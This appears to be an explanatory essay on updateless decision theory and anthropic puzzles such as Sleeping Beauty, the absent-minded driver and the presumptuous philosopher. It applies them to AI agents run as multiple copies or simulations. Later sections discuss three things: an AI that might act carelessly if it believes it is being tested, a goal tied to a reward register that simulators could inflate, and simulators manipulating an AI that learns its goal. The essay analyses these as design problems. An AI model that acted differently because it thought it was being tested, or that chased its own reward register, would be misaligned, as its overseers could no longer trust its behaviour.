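When an ordinary agent observes h, it replaces each environment with what that environment implies from h onwards. An infra-Bayesian agent also keeps two numbers for each environment:

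λ = P(h) and b = P(not h) E[U | not h].

It then scores its next acts by multiplying the expected utility after h by λ and adding b. As before, it takes the lowest total across the environments. The cold store has only one environment, where λ is 0.27 and b is −$6 after an alarm. Neither value depends on what the agent does next, so they don't change its choice. If there are several environments, they can affect the choice because they help determine which environment is worst.

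Counterfactual mugging can be set up with two environments. In one, Omega has predicted that the agent would pay. In the other, it has predicted a refusal. To make the worst case follow the prediction, the designer counts any outcome in which Omega turns out to be wrong as enormously good, so that it is never the worst. After heads, λ is ½ in both environments, and the totals are:

| Environment | b | Total if the agent pays | Total if it refuses |
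|---|---|---|---|
| Omega predicted "pay" | $5,050 | $5,050 | Enormous |
| Omega predicted "refuse" | $50 | Enormous | $100 |

The worst case for paying is $5,050 and the worst case for refusing is $100, so the agent pays. If it had discarded b, the worst cases would have been $0 for paying and $50 for refusing, and it would have refused. Both versions know that the coin landed heads, but only the infra-Bayesian agent, which keeps b, still counts what each environment would have been worth on tails.

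Like the corrected posterior, this rule weights the observed branch by its prior probability and adds the value of the other branches. In the corrected posterior, that value depends directly on the act, whereas here it is a fixed number b for each environment, and the act matters because it changes which environment is worst.

Dynamic consistency follows almost immediately from this rule. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* points out that the agent can update without knowing what its policy prescribes after h. But it does need to know what the policy does in situations where h never occurs, because λ and b depend on that. For a machine with many possible histories, working out b could therefore be as hard as the original search, unless it can estimate the total without examining each branch. Another drawback comes from the worst-case standard. Since the environments have no probabilities, adding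 one far-fetched environment to the set can change the agent's choice as much as adding a likely one.

### Planning a policy after updating

An agent can also evaluate whole policies and still update on what it observes. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies agents that act repeatedly in a world that may contain hidden information about them, and finds two natural ways to extend EDT to this setting. Let h be the history of acts and observations so far, a the next act, o the next observation and f the policy the agent will follow afterwards. An action-evidential agent predicts o using P(o | h, a). A policy-evidential agent uses P(o | h, a, f), so it also treats its later choices as evidence. CDT has only one extension, because intervening on a later act gives no evidence about an earlier observation.

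Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes its hosts want to pet kittens. The agent may meet a kitten later, and can pay a doctor now to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent reasons at the start that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it doesn't have the parasite, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent treats its choice about petting as evidence only once it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

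A policy-evidential agent is an intermediate case. It evaluates policies, as UDT does, but only for the future, and it conditions on everything in the past. If they could look inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem before choosing, both ordinary and policy-evidential agents would avoid looking, because once they knew what was in the box they would take both boxes. An updateless agent has no reason to avoid looking, because it could take only the opaque box even after seeing the million inside.

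Including the future policy doesn't help because of what the paper calls time consistency, which requires the policy's act at every history to be best by the agent's own updated values. Everitt and colleagues ask whether a policy-evidential agent could make rain seem less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rained. It couldn't, because once it was raining, the improbable act would usually not be the best one. The same requirement rules out a plan to pay Omega, since after heads the agent would no longer want to pay. Both this agent and an updateless one do what they planned to do, but the updateless agent keeps to a plan it made earlier, while the policy-evidential agent plans only what it will want to do when the time comes.

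A contract can partly make up for this. In another example, an agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A CDT agent signs if the demon hasn't yet made its prediction, because it can then expect $1 million. The evidential agents don't need the contract, because they would take one box anyway if they hadn't looked.

### What each design has to compute

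The designs need different probabilities and fail in different places. In the table, h is everything the agent has observed and done so far.

| Design | Probabilities it needs | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | The probability of each outcome given a whole policy, for every policy it tries | It may miss the good policies or misjudge rare events |
| Best policy so far | The same, always from the prior | It may switch policies between calls whose payoffs are linked |
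| Posterior with a correction | The posterior given x; the probability of x given each possible answer at x; the probabilities of outcomes without x, given that answer | It may overlook a predictor, magnify a small error or be stuck with a poor policy elsewhere |
| UDT1.01 | The present posterior for effects on the future; earlier selves' conditional estimates for the other effects | Its assumptions may fail, and it may stop at a policy that only small changes can't improve |
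| Infra-Bayesian update | For each environment, the probability of h, the posterior given h, and the probabilities of outcomes given that h doesn't occur | The set may leave out the real environment or include a far-fetched one that dominates the choice |
| Action-evidential EDT | The probability of the next observation given h and the next act | It ignores payoffs in branches that h rules out |
| Policy-evidential EDT | The probability of the next observation given h, the next act and the later policy | It ignores the same payoffs, and may take its own plans as good news about its health |

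## Does an updateless AI need to know which copy it is?

The probabilities in that table all concern what happens in the world. To update, the valve program would have needed something the table leaves out, the probability that its current run was a particular one of several identical runs. Philosophers disagree about how to assign such a probability, and much of the argument concerns a case called Sleeping Beauty.

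Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whichever way it lands. If it landed tails, they then give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell what day it is. What probability should she give to the coin having landed heads?

Armstrong (2017) sets out the two usual answers in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Beauty keeps the ordinary probability for each result of the toss, then treats herself as randomly chosen from the observers in that world, so heads stays at one half. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she treats herself as randomly chosen from all possible observers. The three possible awakenings are equally likely to take place, so each gets a probability of one third.

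| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Both answers have an awkward consequence. Under SSA, Beauty's probability of heads rises to two thirds when the experimenters tell her that it is Monday, even if they won't toss the coin until that night. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, calls this ridiculous, since she is then in the same position as anyone else who has slept well and must predict a fair coin toss. Under SIA, her probability drops from one half on Sunday to one third on waking, though she knew all along that she would wake, and returns to one half when she learns that it is Monday.

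### A ticket at every awakening

An updateless Beauty can leave this dispute alone. Each time she wakes, a machine offers her a ticket for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. In Dai's terms, the heads world calls S once with the input "awake", and the tails world calls it twice with the same input. S answers the same way every time, so Beauty has to compare only "buy" and "decline". If her winnings add up, buying has an expected profit of

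½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

and she should buy at any price below £2/3. She might instead think of her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and care about how well they do on average. The expected profit is then

½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x,

and she should buy only below £1/2. The coin has a probability of one half in both sums, and neither sum contains a probability that today is Monday.

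The most Beauty should pay for a ticket depends on how many tickets she ends up holding, so the price of £2/3 should not be read as her confidence in tails, even though SIA also gives tails two thirds. If the seller cancels and refunds one of the two tickets on tails, the most she should pay falls to £1/2, even if her winnings add up, though she has exactly the same evidence as before about the coin and the day.

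### What copies want for each other

Armstrong builds anthropic decision theory on this and describes it as the anthropic version of UDT. It uses only the coin's ordinary probability, what Beauty values, and the fact that her copies will choose alike, all of which defenders of both SSA and SIA accept. On Sunday she works out which answer she wants her later selves to give and commits them to it, which works as long as they share her goals.

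In one variant, there is no Sunday, and a machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Armstrong argues that a problem's history makes no difference if the agents, choices, probabilities and results are the same. Suppose a second drug made Beauty forget everything before Monday, and someone offered to sell her the memory back before she chose. It would be odd to pay, because nothing in that memory would help her decide. So the newly created people should buy at the same prices as Beauty.

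The price does depend on whom Beauty cares about. If she averages over her own copies and n other people, her highest price is £2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n). This is 50 pence with nobody else and about 65 pence with ten others, and it approaches 67 pence as n grows. SSA has a similar difficulty because its probabilities depend on the reference class, the group of observers one counts. Armstrong identifies the reference class with the people Beauty cares about.

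Selfish people are harder to describe. Call the two people the machine can create Beauty and Snow White. They think exactly alike, and on heads the machine creates one of them at random. Beauty might care only about her own body, or she might care about whoever has her mind if only one such person exists. If both women would buy the ticket, the results from Beauty's point of view are:

| World | Probability | She cares about her body | She cares about her mind |
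|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 |

A defender of CDT could object that these sums treat the two women's choices as linked, even though neither causes the other. Armstrong replies that any selfish agent would want everyone to reason this way.

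To cover agents who aren't identical, Armstrong introduces a "self-confirming linking", a claim about how two agents' choices are related that comes true if both believe it. Suppose each of two agents has an even chance of valuing a ticket at 5 pence more than its face value because she likes the colour. The claim that they will choose alike is self-confirming at any price below 67 pence or above 72. Between those prices, an agent who likes the colour would buy and one who doesn't would decline, so the linking fails and neither buys. An agent that follows Armstrong's theory adopts such a linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities. He assumes that the agents have an agreed way to share the gains, which could be the hardest part if they want different things.

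### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Philosophers often reject SIA because of a story by Nick Bostrom. Two theories of physics, T1 and T2, fit the evidence equally well, but there are a trillion observers if T1 is true and a trillion trillion if T2 is true (Bostrom's own figures are larger, but the argument is the same). Physicists are about to do a simple experiment to find out which theory is right when a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because T2 has a trillion times as many observers and is therefore a trillion times as likely.

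Dai turns the story into a decision. The experiment costs one dollar. If people skip it and assume T2, they will build a power plant based on T2, and if T1 is true, the plant will blow up and kill someone. Suppose every observer faces this choice and runs S, and let a death be as bad as losing D dollars. The total costs are:

| Policy | If T1 is true | If T2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Do the experiment | $10^12 | $10^24 |
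| Skip it | D × 10^12 | $0 |

Each theory has a prior of one half. An agent that adds up costs over all observers should skip the experiment unless D, the dollar cost of a death, is more than about a trillion dollars. The philosopher reaches the same threshold by comparing a sure loss of $1 with a one in a trillion chance of a death. An agent that averages costs over the observers in each universe compares $1 with D/2, so it does the experiment if D is more than $2.

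The philosopher's conclusion looks absurd as a claim about physics. As a policy, skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. Dai compares this to asking whether it could be worth torturing one person to prevent a speck of dust in each of a vast number of eyes. People disagree about that too, but they disagree about how to add up harms.

The number of observers matters here only because each one runs S. As Armstrong points out, if there is just one such philosopher in each universe, he has no reason to favour the larger universe. In the updateless calculation, each universe then calls S once, so even an agent that adds up costs does the experiment if D is more than $2.

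### Does this only move the problem?

Dai concludes that UDT turns problems about self-location into ethical problems. The doomsday argument is another example. Suppose ordinary evidence makes it equally likely that humanity will die out soon, with 100 billion humans in total, or settle the galaxy, with 100 trillion. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. If you are a random pick from all humans, as under SSA, that birth rank is a thousand times less likely in the larger population, so the probability that humanity will settle the galaxy falls from one half to about one in a thousand.

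Armstrong considers an updateless agent that wants the highest average welfare. It chooses between a ticket that pays £1 if humanity settles the galaxy and one that pays £1 if a separate fair coin lands heads. The settlement ticket pays only when there are 100 trillion people, so £1 hardly raises the average. The coin ticket sometimes pays when the population is smaller, so it is worth about 500 times as much to this agent. The agent therefore bets as if it expected doom, even though it still gives settlement a probability of one half.

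Some of Dai's readers felt that this only hides the problem, since someone who doesn't know whether to add or average has exchanged one hard question for another. One reader also thought that some questions about self-location must have factual answers. In this reader's view, a person who had gone through many copying experiments would remember some frequency of results, so surely there is a fact about what frequency to expect.

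Dai replied with an experiment in which guessing according to the remembered frequency leads to a worse result. In each round, experimenters take a man labelled A and make two copies of him, B and C. Without seeing their labels, all three guess "A" or "not A". For each correct guess, the experimenters make another copy of the guesser and give that copy a cake. They then delete everyone except A and start again. The surviving man remembers being A every time, but his copies get two cakes a round if all three guess "not A" and only one if all three guess "A".

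The reader objected that deleting people to change the frequency is cheating. If one counts everyone who learned his label, only a third were A. That count gives the right bet, but it does so because each copy's cake matters equally. If only the survivor's cakes mattered, "A" would be the better guess. So Dai's answer about bets is good, but it leaves open what the man should expect to see when he learns his label.

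Moving the problem into the AI's goal is useful to a designer, who has to specify that goal anyway, including whether to add or average. Neal complains that a reference class reflects an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything, and so shouldn't affect anyone's beliefs about facts. Dai and Armstrong can agree, because in their calculations that judgement affects only what the agent does.

UDT is less useful to someone who just wants to know how long humanity will last. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 LessWrong post, treats rules for self-location as rules for forming beliefs about the world from the fact that "I" observe something. Someone can ask how likely early extinction is, given their birth rank, without having a bet in mind, and Dai's conversion doesn't answer that question.

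### Conditioning on every memory

Neal tries to answer such questions without self-locating probabilities. Under his proposal, "full non-indexical conditioning", a person conditions on the fact that someone with exactly her memories exists, but not on the fact that she is that person.

In Sleeping Beauty, small details then matter. A fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. Let ε be the chance that a given awakening includes exactly what Beauty is now experiencing. On heads there is one chance for this to happen, and on tails there are two, so the probability that it happens at least once is 2ε − ε². The probability of heads is therefore

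ε / (ε + 2ε − ε²) = 1/(3 − ε).

For a person, ε is tiny and the probability of heads is almost exactly one third. Neal thinks it is arguably impossible for a person to have exactly the same experience twice. But it is easy to give a program the same input twice, and then ε is 1 and the probability of heads is one half.

The updateless price for the ticket doesn't depend on ε. If winnings add up, it is £2/3. As ε rises, tails becomes less likely given the experience, but an AI that buys after that experience buys more tickets on tails, because the same experience is more likely to occur twice. These effects cancel exactly, so a designer who knows how often each world calls S can set the price without deciding whether the runs are distinguishable.

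Neal supports the answer of one third by adding a Prince, whom the experimenters wake on both days however the coin lands, and who also forgets Monday. If he wakes and finds Beauty awake, he should assign heads a probability of one third, because she is certain to be awake if the coin landed tails but has only a one-half chance of being awake if it landed heads. Beauty knows everything he knows, so it is hard to see why she should disagree.

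His "Sailor's Child" problem involves no drugs. A sailor visits two ports, with a woman in each who wants his child. He tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he has a child with each woman. If it lands heads, he has only one child, in the port that comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child and know all this, but you haven't seen the guidebook. Your birth was certain on tails and had an even chance on heads, so the probability that you are an only child is one third. If you learn that your port comes first in the guidebook, your birth was certain either way, and the probability rises to one half.

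Each possible child has a different mother and lives in a different city, so ordinary conditioning is enough. One can argue that this holds whenever there are no duplicates, even if you would have died otherwise and observed nothing. Suppose there is an even chance that someone has put a bomb on one of two roads, picked at random. You take the left road and arrive safely. The probability of a bomb on the right road rises from a quarter to a third, just as it would if the bomb were replaced by a roadblock or a coat of pink paint. If you treated the bomb differently, your probabilities might, strangely, depend on whether you would have glimpsed it before it went off, since a traveller who glimpsed it would have been alive to update normally.

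How you got the evidence still matters. If you search one of the sailor's ports and find a child, tails becomes twice as likely as heads. If a friend searches both ports and brings you one child picked at random, you learn nothing about the coin, because your friend would have found a child whether the coin landed heads or tails.

*Your existence is informative* argues for using stronger evidence than Neal does. "This planet has life" rules out more than "some planet has life", because life could have arisen elsewhere without you. The difference is negligible if your memories are detailed enough to pick you out, but it matters in a universe so large that someone with your memories almost certainly exists whichever theory is true. Neal's method can't distinguish between the theories in that case, and he restricts his main argument to smaller universes. Armstrong's theory still works with infinitely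 many observers if the agent's utilities are bounded, but an agent that adds up dollars over all of them has no finite totals to compare.

### When a choice affects who exists

An agent that conditions on its own existence can make very bad choices if those choices affect whether it exists. Benja Fallenstein gives an example in which Omega wakes a woman in 2100. Humanity has either flourished or died out, each with a prior probability of one half. Omega gives her a button if humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that she would press it, or if humanity has died out and Omega predicted that she wouldn't. Otherwise she gets no button. Pressing the button does nothing except cause her great pain.

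Suppose humanity's survival is worth 1,000,000, the pain is worth −1, and Omega is never wrong. Under the prior, the policy of pressing has an expected value of 499,999.5, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of 500,000. Humanity is equally likely to survive under both policies, so an updateless agent refuses, which avoids the pain.

An agent that conditions on "I exist and am holding the button" separately for each policy gets a different answer. It reasons that if it would press, it must be in the world where humanity flourished, which is worth 999,999, and that if it would refuse, humanity is extinct and the world is worth nothing. It therefore presses the button to save humanity, but pressing only brings it pain.

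Fallenstein considers a repair in which the agent keeps its prior but assigns zero value to every world where nobody holds the button. Pressing is then worth ½ × 999,999 and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent still presses. Unlike ordinary updating, the repair also requires a utility for not existing. Adding the same amount to every outcome's utility normally doesn't affect an agent's choices, but here it could change whether the agent chose to bring itself into existence.

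The example is less damaging to a CDT agent. Once it holds the button, it reasons that pressing can't affect what has already happened to humanity, so it refuses to press. The problem comes from treating one's own choice as evidence about the past, as in the case of the researcher who sends a message about a scandal. Fallenstein raises another worry that also applies to CDT. A predictor might work out an agent's answer without ever running the agent. The reasoning it works out may include the step "I exist, so the other possibilities don't matter" even though no such agent exists, and the answer still affects the real world. An agent therefore can't safely assume that it exists if someone else's behaviour may depend on its conclusion.

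### An AI that may be in a simulation

If a predictor does simulate the agent, the agent may wonder whether it is the simulation. Neal raises this about the usual version of Newcomb's problem, in which the second box is opaque. He would find the case for taking both boxes convincing, except that he sees no plausible way to predict a person's choice so accurately without simulating her. She can't know that she isn't the simulation, and if she is, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real person's opaque box or leave it empty. Neal concludes that she should take only the opaque box, provided she cares what the real person gets.

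The same doubt can arise with more copies. An AI receives an input and must answer A or B. One call is real, and 999 others with the same input are simulated. In the real call, A is worth 1,000,000 and B is worth nothing. In each simulated call, B is worth 1 and A is worth nothing. These amounts measure value to a goal about the whole world, such as keeping people supplied with food. The simulated calls matter to that goal only because answering B in them saves a little electricity.

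An updateless agent compares 1,000,000 for A with 999 for B, and answers A. An updating agent might first consider which call it is. It gives a probability of 1/1000 to being the real one, so its expected gain for its own call is 1,000 from A and 0.999 from B. These are the updateless agent's figures divided by the number of calls, so it also answers A, although it is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. For both agents, B is better only if it gains more than about 1,001 in each simulated call.

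So an AI with this goal needs to know how many calls there might be and what depends on each, but it doesn't need to settle whether it is simulated. An engineer worried that such an AI would behave carelessly because it believes it is in a test should examine both that belief and the stakes the AI assigns to the real world.

### Goals that contain the word "my"

Now suppose the AI's goal is to maximise "my reward", a number in a register on the machine it runs on. Whoever runs the simulations can make that number as large as they like at almost no cost. Let B add 2,000 to the register in each simulated call, while A still adds 1,000,000 in the real one. The right answer now depends on what "my" means:

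| Meaning of "my reward" | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| The register on the original machine | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| The total of all the registers | 1,000,000 | 1,998,000 |
| The average of all the registers | 1,000 | 1,998 |
| The register of the run now choosing | Depends on which run it is | Depends on which run it is |

With the meanings in the first three rows, the designer can score each policy without a self-locating belief. In the last row, the goal doesn't assign a single value to the whole history of the world, so UDT has nothing to maximise. An agent with that goal needs a probability for which run it is. If it thinks each of the thousand runs is equally likely, it gets 1,000 for A and 1,998 for B, so it answers B.

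In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai gives a reason to avoid such a goal. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist could become either copy, so it wants the chooser to pick the two units for the other. After the copying, the chooser cares only about its own pleasure and picks the one unit. The egoist would therefore rewrite itself in advance so that the chooser picks the two units, much as a CDT agent rewrites itself before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy.

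Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent. Its utility could depend only on what it perceives. It could start out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Or it could have a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent, written in at creation. The first two kinds of agent refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging and have reason to rewrite themselves. The third kind doesn't, and an engineer could build one, though people aren't born with such descriptions in their brains.

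A commenter suggested that a goal could point to its owner without describing it, as an address in a computer's memory points to whatever that computer stores there. But if the program is copied to another computer, the same address points to different data. A designer who wants the copy to keep serving the original has to replace the pointer with something that refers to the same thing on both machines, such as a serial number. Each copy may still have to work out which machine it is on to act, as a warehouse robot works out which aisle it is in.

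Some people will think that the goal in the last row is just selfishness, and that an agent may have it even if it would be wise to get rid of it. A comment under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* suggests that updating on self-location may be correct for agents whose values refer to themselves in this way, and that humans happen to be such agents. If so, the third part of the claim is true of machines whose goals concern the world, but false of people and of any machine built to want things for "me, now".

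### Goals the AI has to learn

In the simulation example, the AI's goal was given, but a designer may want the AI to learn its goal by watching people. The AI then can't compare 1,000,000 with 999 at the start, because it needs a goal to work out what is at stake in each call.

Suppose someone who wants the answer B runs the 999 simulations and fills them with characters who look just like the people in the real call. The people the AI has watched could be real, in which case A serves them, or they could be the simulator's characters, in which case what they "really" want is B. If the AI gives each call equal weight, it puts 99.9% probability on their being characters. It might then conclude that its goal is to please the simulator, and by that goal the simulated calls could have the higher stakes. The updateless standard doesn't prevent this mistake, because an agent that never updates on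 which call it is in still has to decide whose wishes it is learning about from its data.

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, discusses Paul Christiano's related worry that simulators could manipulate an AI through its predictions. Wyeth used to think that if a good reasoner took the simulation seriously, people should too, so it wouldn't really count as an attack. He has since partly changed his mind.

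The designer of an AI that learns its goal could specify that only the wishes of people outside any simulation count. The AI could then ignore the simulated calls when learning its goal, and it would answer A again. But the designer would have to define "outside any simulation" precisely enough for a program to use, and it is unclear how to do that.

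## Can self-locating beliefs recover the updateless policy?

A defender of updating can accept that an updateless agent does well without knowing which copy it is, but still think its method is indirect. She would say that an agent that refuses to pay Omega has misjudged where it might be, and that with the right self-locating beliefs it could update, follow CDT and still do what the best policy prescribes. This is the strongest argument against the third part of the claim, and theorems support it for a large class of problems.

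### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard test case in *On the interpretation of decision problems with imperfect recall* (1997). A man is driving home along a road with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

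His policy is therefore a single number, the probability p that he continues when he reaches an exit. Before he sets off, its expected utility is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing is worth only 1, and always exiting is worth nothing.

The trouble starts when he reaches an exit. Under the best plan, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so he gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose he now reconsiders the plan and thinks of continuing with probability q from here on. He expects

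0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q),

which is highest at q = 1/3. He wants to drop his plan, though he always knew he would reach an exit. As Battigalli (1997) summarises Piccione and Rubinstein's point, a plan that is ex ante optimal need not be time consistent, even if the driver's preferences over outcomes never change.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the driver controls only the exit he is at. If he comes to another, he will decide again there, so for now he should take that decision as given. Suppose he expects to continue with probability p. His probabilities for the two exits are then 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p). At the first exit, continuing is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, and exiting is worth nothing. At the second, continuing is worth 1 and exiting is worth 4. Overall, he gains

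[(4 − 3p) − 3p] / (1 + p) = (4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

by continuing. This is positive if p is below 2/3, negative if p is above 2/3, and zero exactly at 2/3. A driver who expects to follow the best plan has no reason to depart from it. When he wanted to switch to 1/3, he had counted the second exit twice, once as a place where he might be and once as a place his present decision would reach.

This is CDT, since he varies one act and holds the rest of his behaviour fixed. His probabilities come from SIA, which weights each place by how often he expects to be there. But at p = 2/3, exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to choose that rate over another. The policy is only what decision theorists call ratifiable, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it can't gain by changing a single act.

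### Four prices for one ticket

The same kind of double counting appears in Sleeping Beauty. If her winnings add up, Beauty's best policy is to buy the ticket, which pays £1 on tails, at any price below £2/3. An updating Beauty can follow CDT or EDT and can use SSA or SIA, so she has four ways to reach a highest price:

| | SSA: tails has probability 1/2 | SIA: tails has probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
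| CDT: she counts only the ticket in front of her | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| EDT: on tails, she counts the tickets from both awakenings | £2/3 | £4/5 |

CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA both give the updateless price. Each counts the second awakening once, CDT with SIA in Beauty's probability for tails and EDT with SSA in the number of tickets. CDT with SSA doesn't count it at all, so at 60 pence Beauty turns down tickets that would earn her 10 pence on average.

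EDT with SIA counts the second awakening twice. Beauty therefore buys at 75 pence, losing 75 pence on heads and gaining 50 pence on tails. On Sunday, someone could also sell her a fair bet that wins 62.5 pence on heads and loses 62.5 pence on tails. She would then lose 12.5 pence overall however the coin landed.

We can't conclude much about other bets from one ticket, but Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, gives a general result for what he calls additive games. In these games, Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows when she does, and her total payoff is the sum of the amounts from each choice. Conitzer proves that CDT with SIA always achieves the highest ex ante expected payoff in an additive game, while CDT with SSA sometimes doesn't.

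His proof regroups a sum, much like the earlier proof for an agent that acts once in each world. Take all the awakenings at which Beauty has the same information. Let P(v) be the prior probability of the coin result that leads to awakening v, and let π(v, a) be what act a adds to her winnings there. Choosing a at all these awakenings contributes

Σ P(v) π(v, a)

to the ex ante expected payoff. SIA gives each awakening the probability P(v) divided by a number that is the same for all of them, so the act that looks best by SIA also makes the largest contribution. A machine that receives the same input twice in one world can therefore update and still carry out the best policy, provided the two calls don't interact.

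### Why the two agree

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) allows calls to interact. In the environments it considers, an agent without memory passes through a series of states. In each state, the agent receives an observation and picks an act, perhaps at random, using only that observation. The act helps determine the next state, and the utility depends on the final state. The expected number of steps must be finite. The absent-minded driver fits this description, and so do transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent.

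Taylor proves that every ex ante optimal policy in such an environment is ratifiable for an agent that follows CDT and uses SIA. Suppose the agent increases the probability of some act on one observation by a small amount ε. The chance that this changes its behaviour at two different steps is of order ε², which is small enough to ignore. The effect on expected utility is then ε times the gain from changing a single act, summed over every state with that observation and weighted by how often the agent expects to visit it. Those weights are proportional to SIA's probabilities. If CDT with SIA preferred another act, a small shift towards it would therefore raise ex ante expected utility, which is impossible if the policy is already optimal.

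The driver's figures fit this exactly. The slope of 4p − 3p² is 4 − 6p, which equals his gain from continuing multiplied by 1 + p, the number of exits he expects to reach. An agent that follows CDT with SIA is in effect calculating the slope of expected utility under the prior.

A comment under Taylor's post shows that the best policy is also consistent with EDT combined with SSA. SSA divides a world's probability among the copies in it, EDT then treats all those copies as acting together, and the two steps cancel. This version of SSA compares only copies with exactly the same observation. According to the comment, the result can fail if EDT also links copies whose observations differ.

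Suppose, for example, that on tails Beauty wakes once in a red room and once in a blue one, and on heads she wakes in only one of them, picked at random. She is certain to see red walls on tails and has an even chance of seeing them on heads, so when she sees them, this version of SSA gives tails a probability of two thirds. If she also expects to make the same choice in the blue room, she counts two tickets on tails and pays up to £4/5 for each, the same mistake as with EDT and SIA. With CDT and SIA, she still pays at most £2/3. Two inputs from a robot's camera are hardly ever identical, so an engineer who relied on EDT with SSA would often run into this overpayment.

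### Ratifiable but worse

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false. Suppose an agent wakes twice, can't tell the awakenings apart, and answers A or B each time. It gets 10 if it answers A twice, 20 if it answers B twice, and 0 if the answers differ. An updateless agent compares 10 with 20 and answers B.

An agent that follows CDT and expects to answer A at the other awakening compares 10 for A with 0 for B, so it answers A. "Always A" is therefore ratifiable, though it earns half as much as "always B". Answering A with probability 2/3 is also ratifiable, because A is then worth 10 × 2/3 and B is worth 20 × 1/3, which are equal. That policy is worth only 6.67, less than any other. A and B are worth the same wherever the slope of the policy's expected value is zero, which can be at a minimum as well as a maximum.

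Better self-locating beliefs can't help here. The agent assigns each awakening an undisputed probability of one half, and it would give the same answer even if it knew which awakening this was. It also correctly predicts its answer at the other awakening. EDT does better in this case because it treats answering B as evidence that the agent also answers B at the other awakening. But if the agent sees "1" at one awakening and "2" at the other, and its version of EDT links its answers only when the observations are identical, it can also get stuck on A, just as UDT 1.0 can get stuck on $10 in the coin game.

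Conitzer gives an example in which CDT leads to a worse policy. Beauty wakes three times, with no coin toss, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that her other two choices match each other. Pressing Right now then raises her payment from $200 to $300 if both are Left, and from nothing to $100 if both are Right. So she presses Right every time and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have earned her $200.

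This doesn't contradict Taylor's theorem, because the theorem applies to agents that can choose at random. If Beauty can randomize, her best policy is to press Right about 15% of the time, which is worth about $221, and this policy is ratifiable. But pressing Right every time is also ratifiable, and so is pressing it about 85% of the time, which is worth about $79 and is the worst she can do.

Game theorists treat ratifiable policies as a kind of equilibrium among players who share a goal, with a separate player for each visit to an exit. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend an approach of this kind from Piccione and Rubinstein to games with several players, and prove that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall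 Games*, study two equilibrium concepts for a single player. One combines CDT with a general form of SIA, and the other combines EDT with a form of SSA. They present both as alternatives to ex ante optimality. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, continue this work and include teams among their examples. The matching problem has three equilibria, and only one of them is worth 20, so an agent that looks for an equilibrium may settle on one of the others.

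### Prediction as simulation

Taylor's theorem covers predictors that run a copy of the agent, and in those cases an updating agent can do what UDT recommends for reasons a follower of CDT would accept. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, begin with Neal's argument about the usual version of Newcomb's problem. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that it is the predictor's simulation, taking only the opaque box has an expected gain of $499,500, which is half of $1 million minus half of $1,000. The agent's act affects either the prediction or the real choice, and the agent doesn't know which, whereas in FDT one decision settles both.

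The same reasoning works for counterfactual mugging if Omega simulates the agent when the coin lands tails. Under SIA, an agent that sees "heads" gives itself an even chance of being the simulation. Paying costs $100 if the agent is real and earns $10,000 if it is simulated, so the agent expects to gain $4,950 by paying, and it pays. A policy of paying has the same expected gain before the toss.

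The agent must doubt that the coin really landed heads, as it must under Demski's subjective-state calibration. It must also care about the real agent's balance even if it is itself the simulation.

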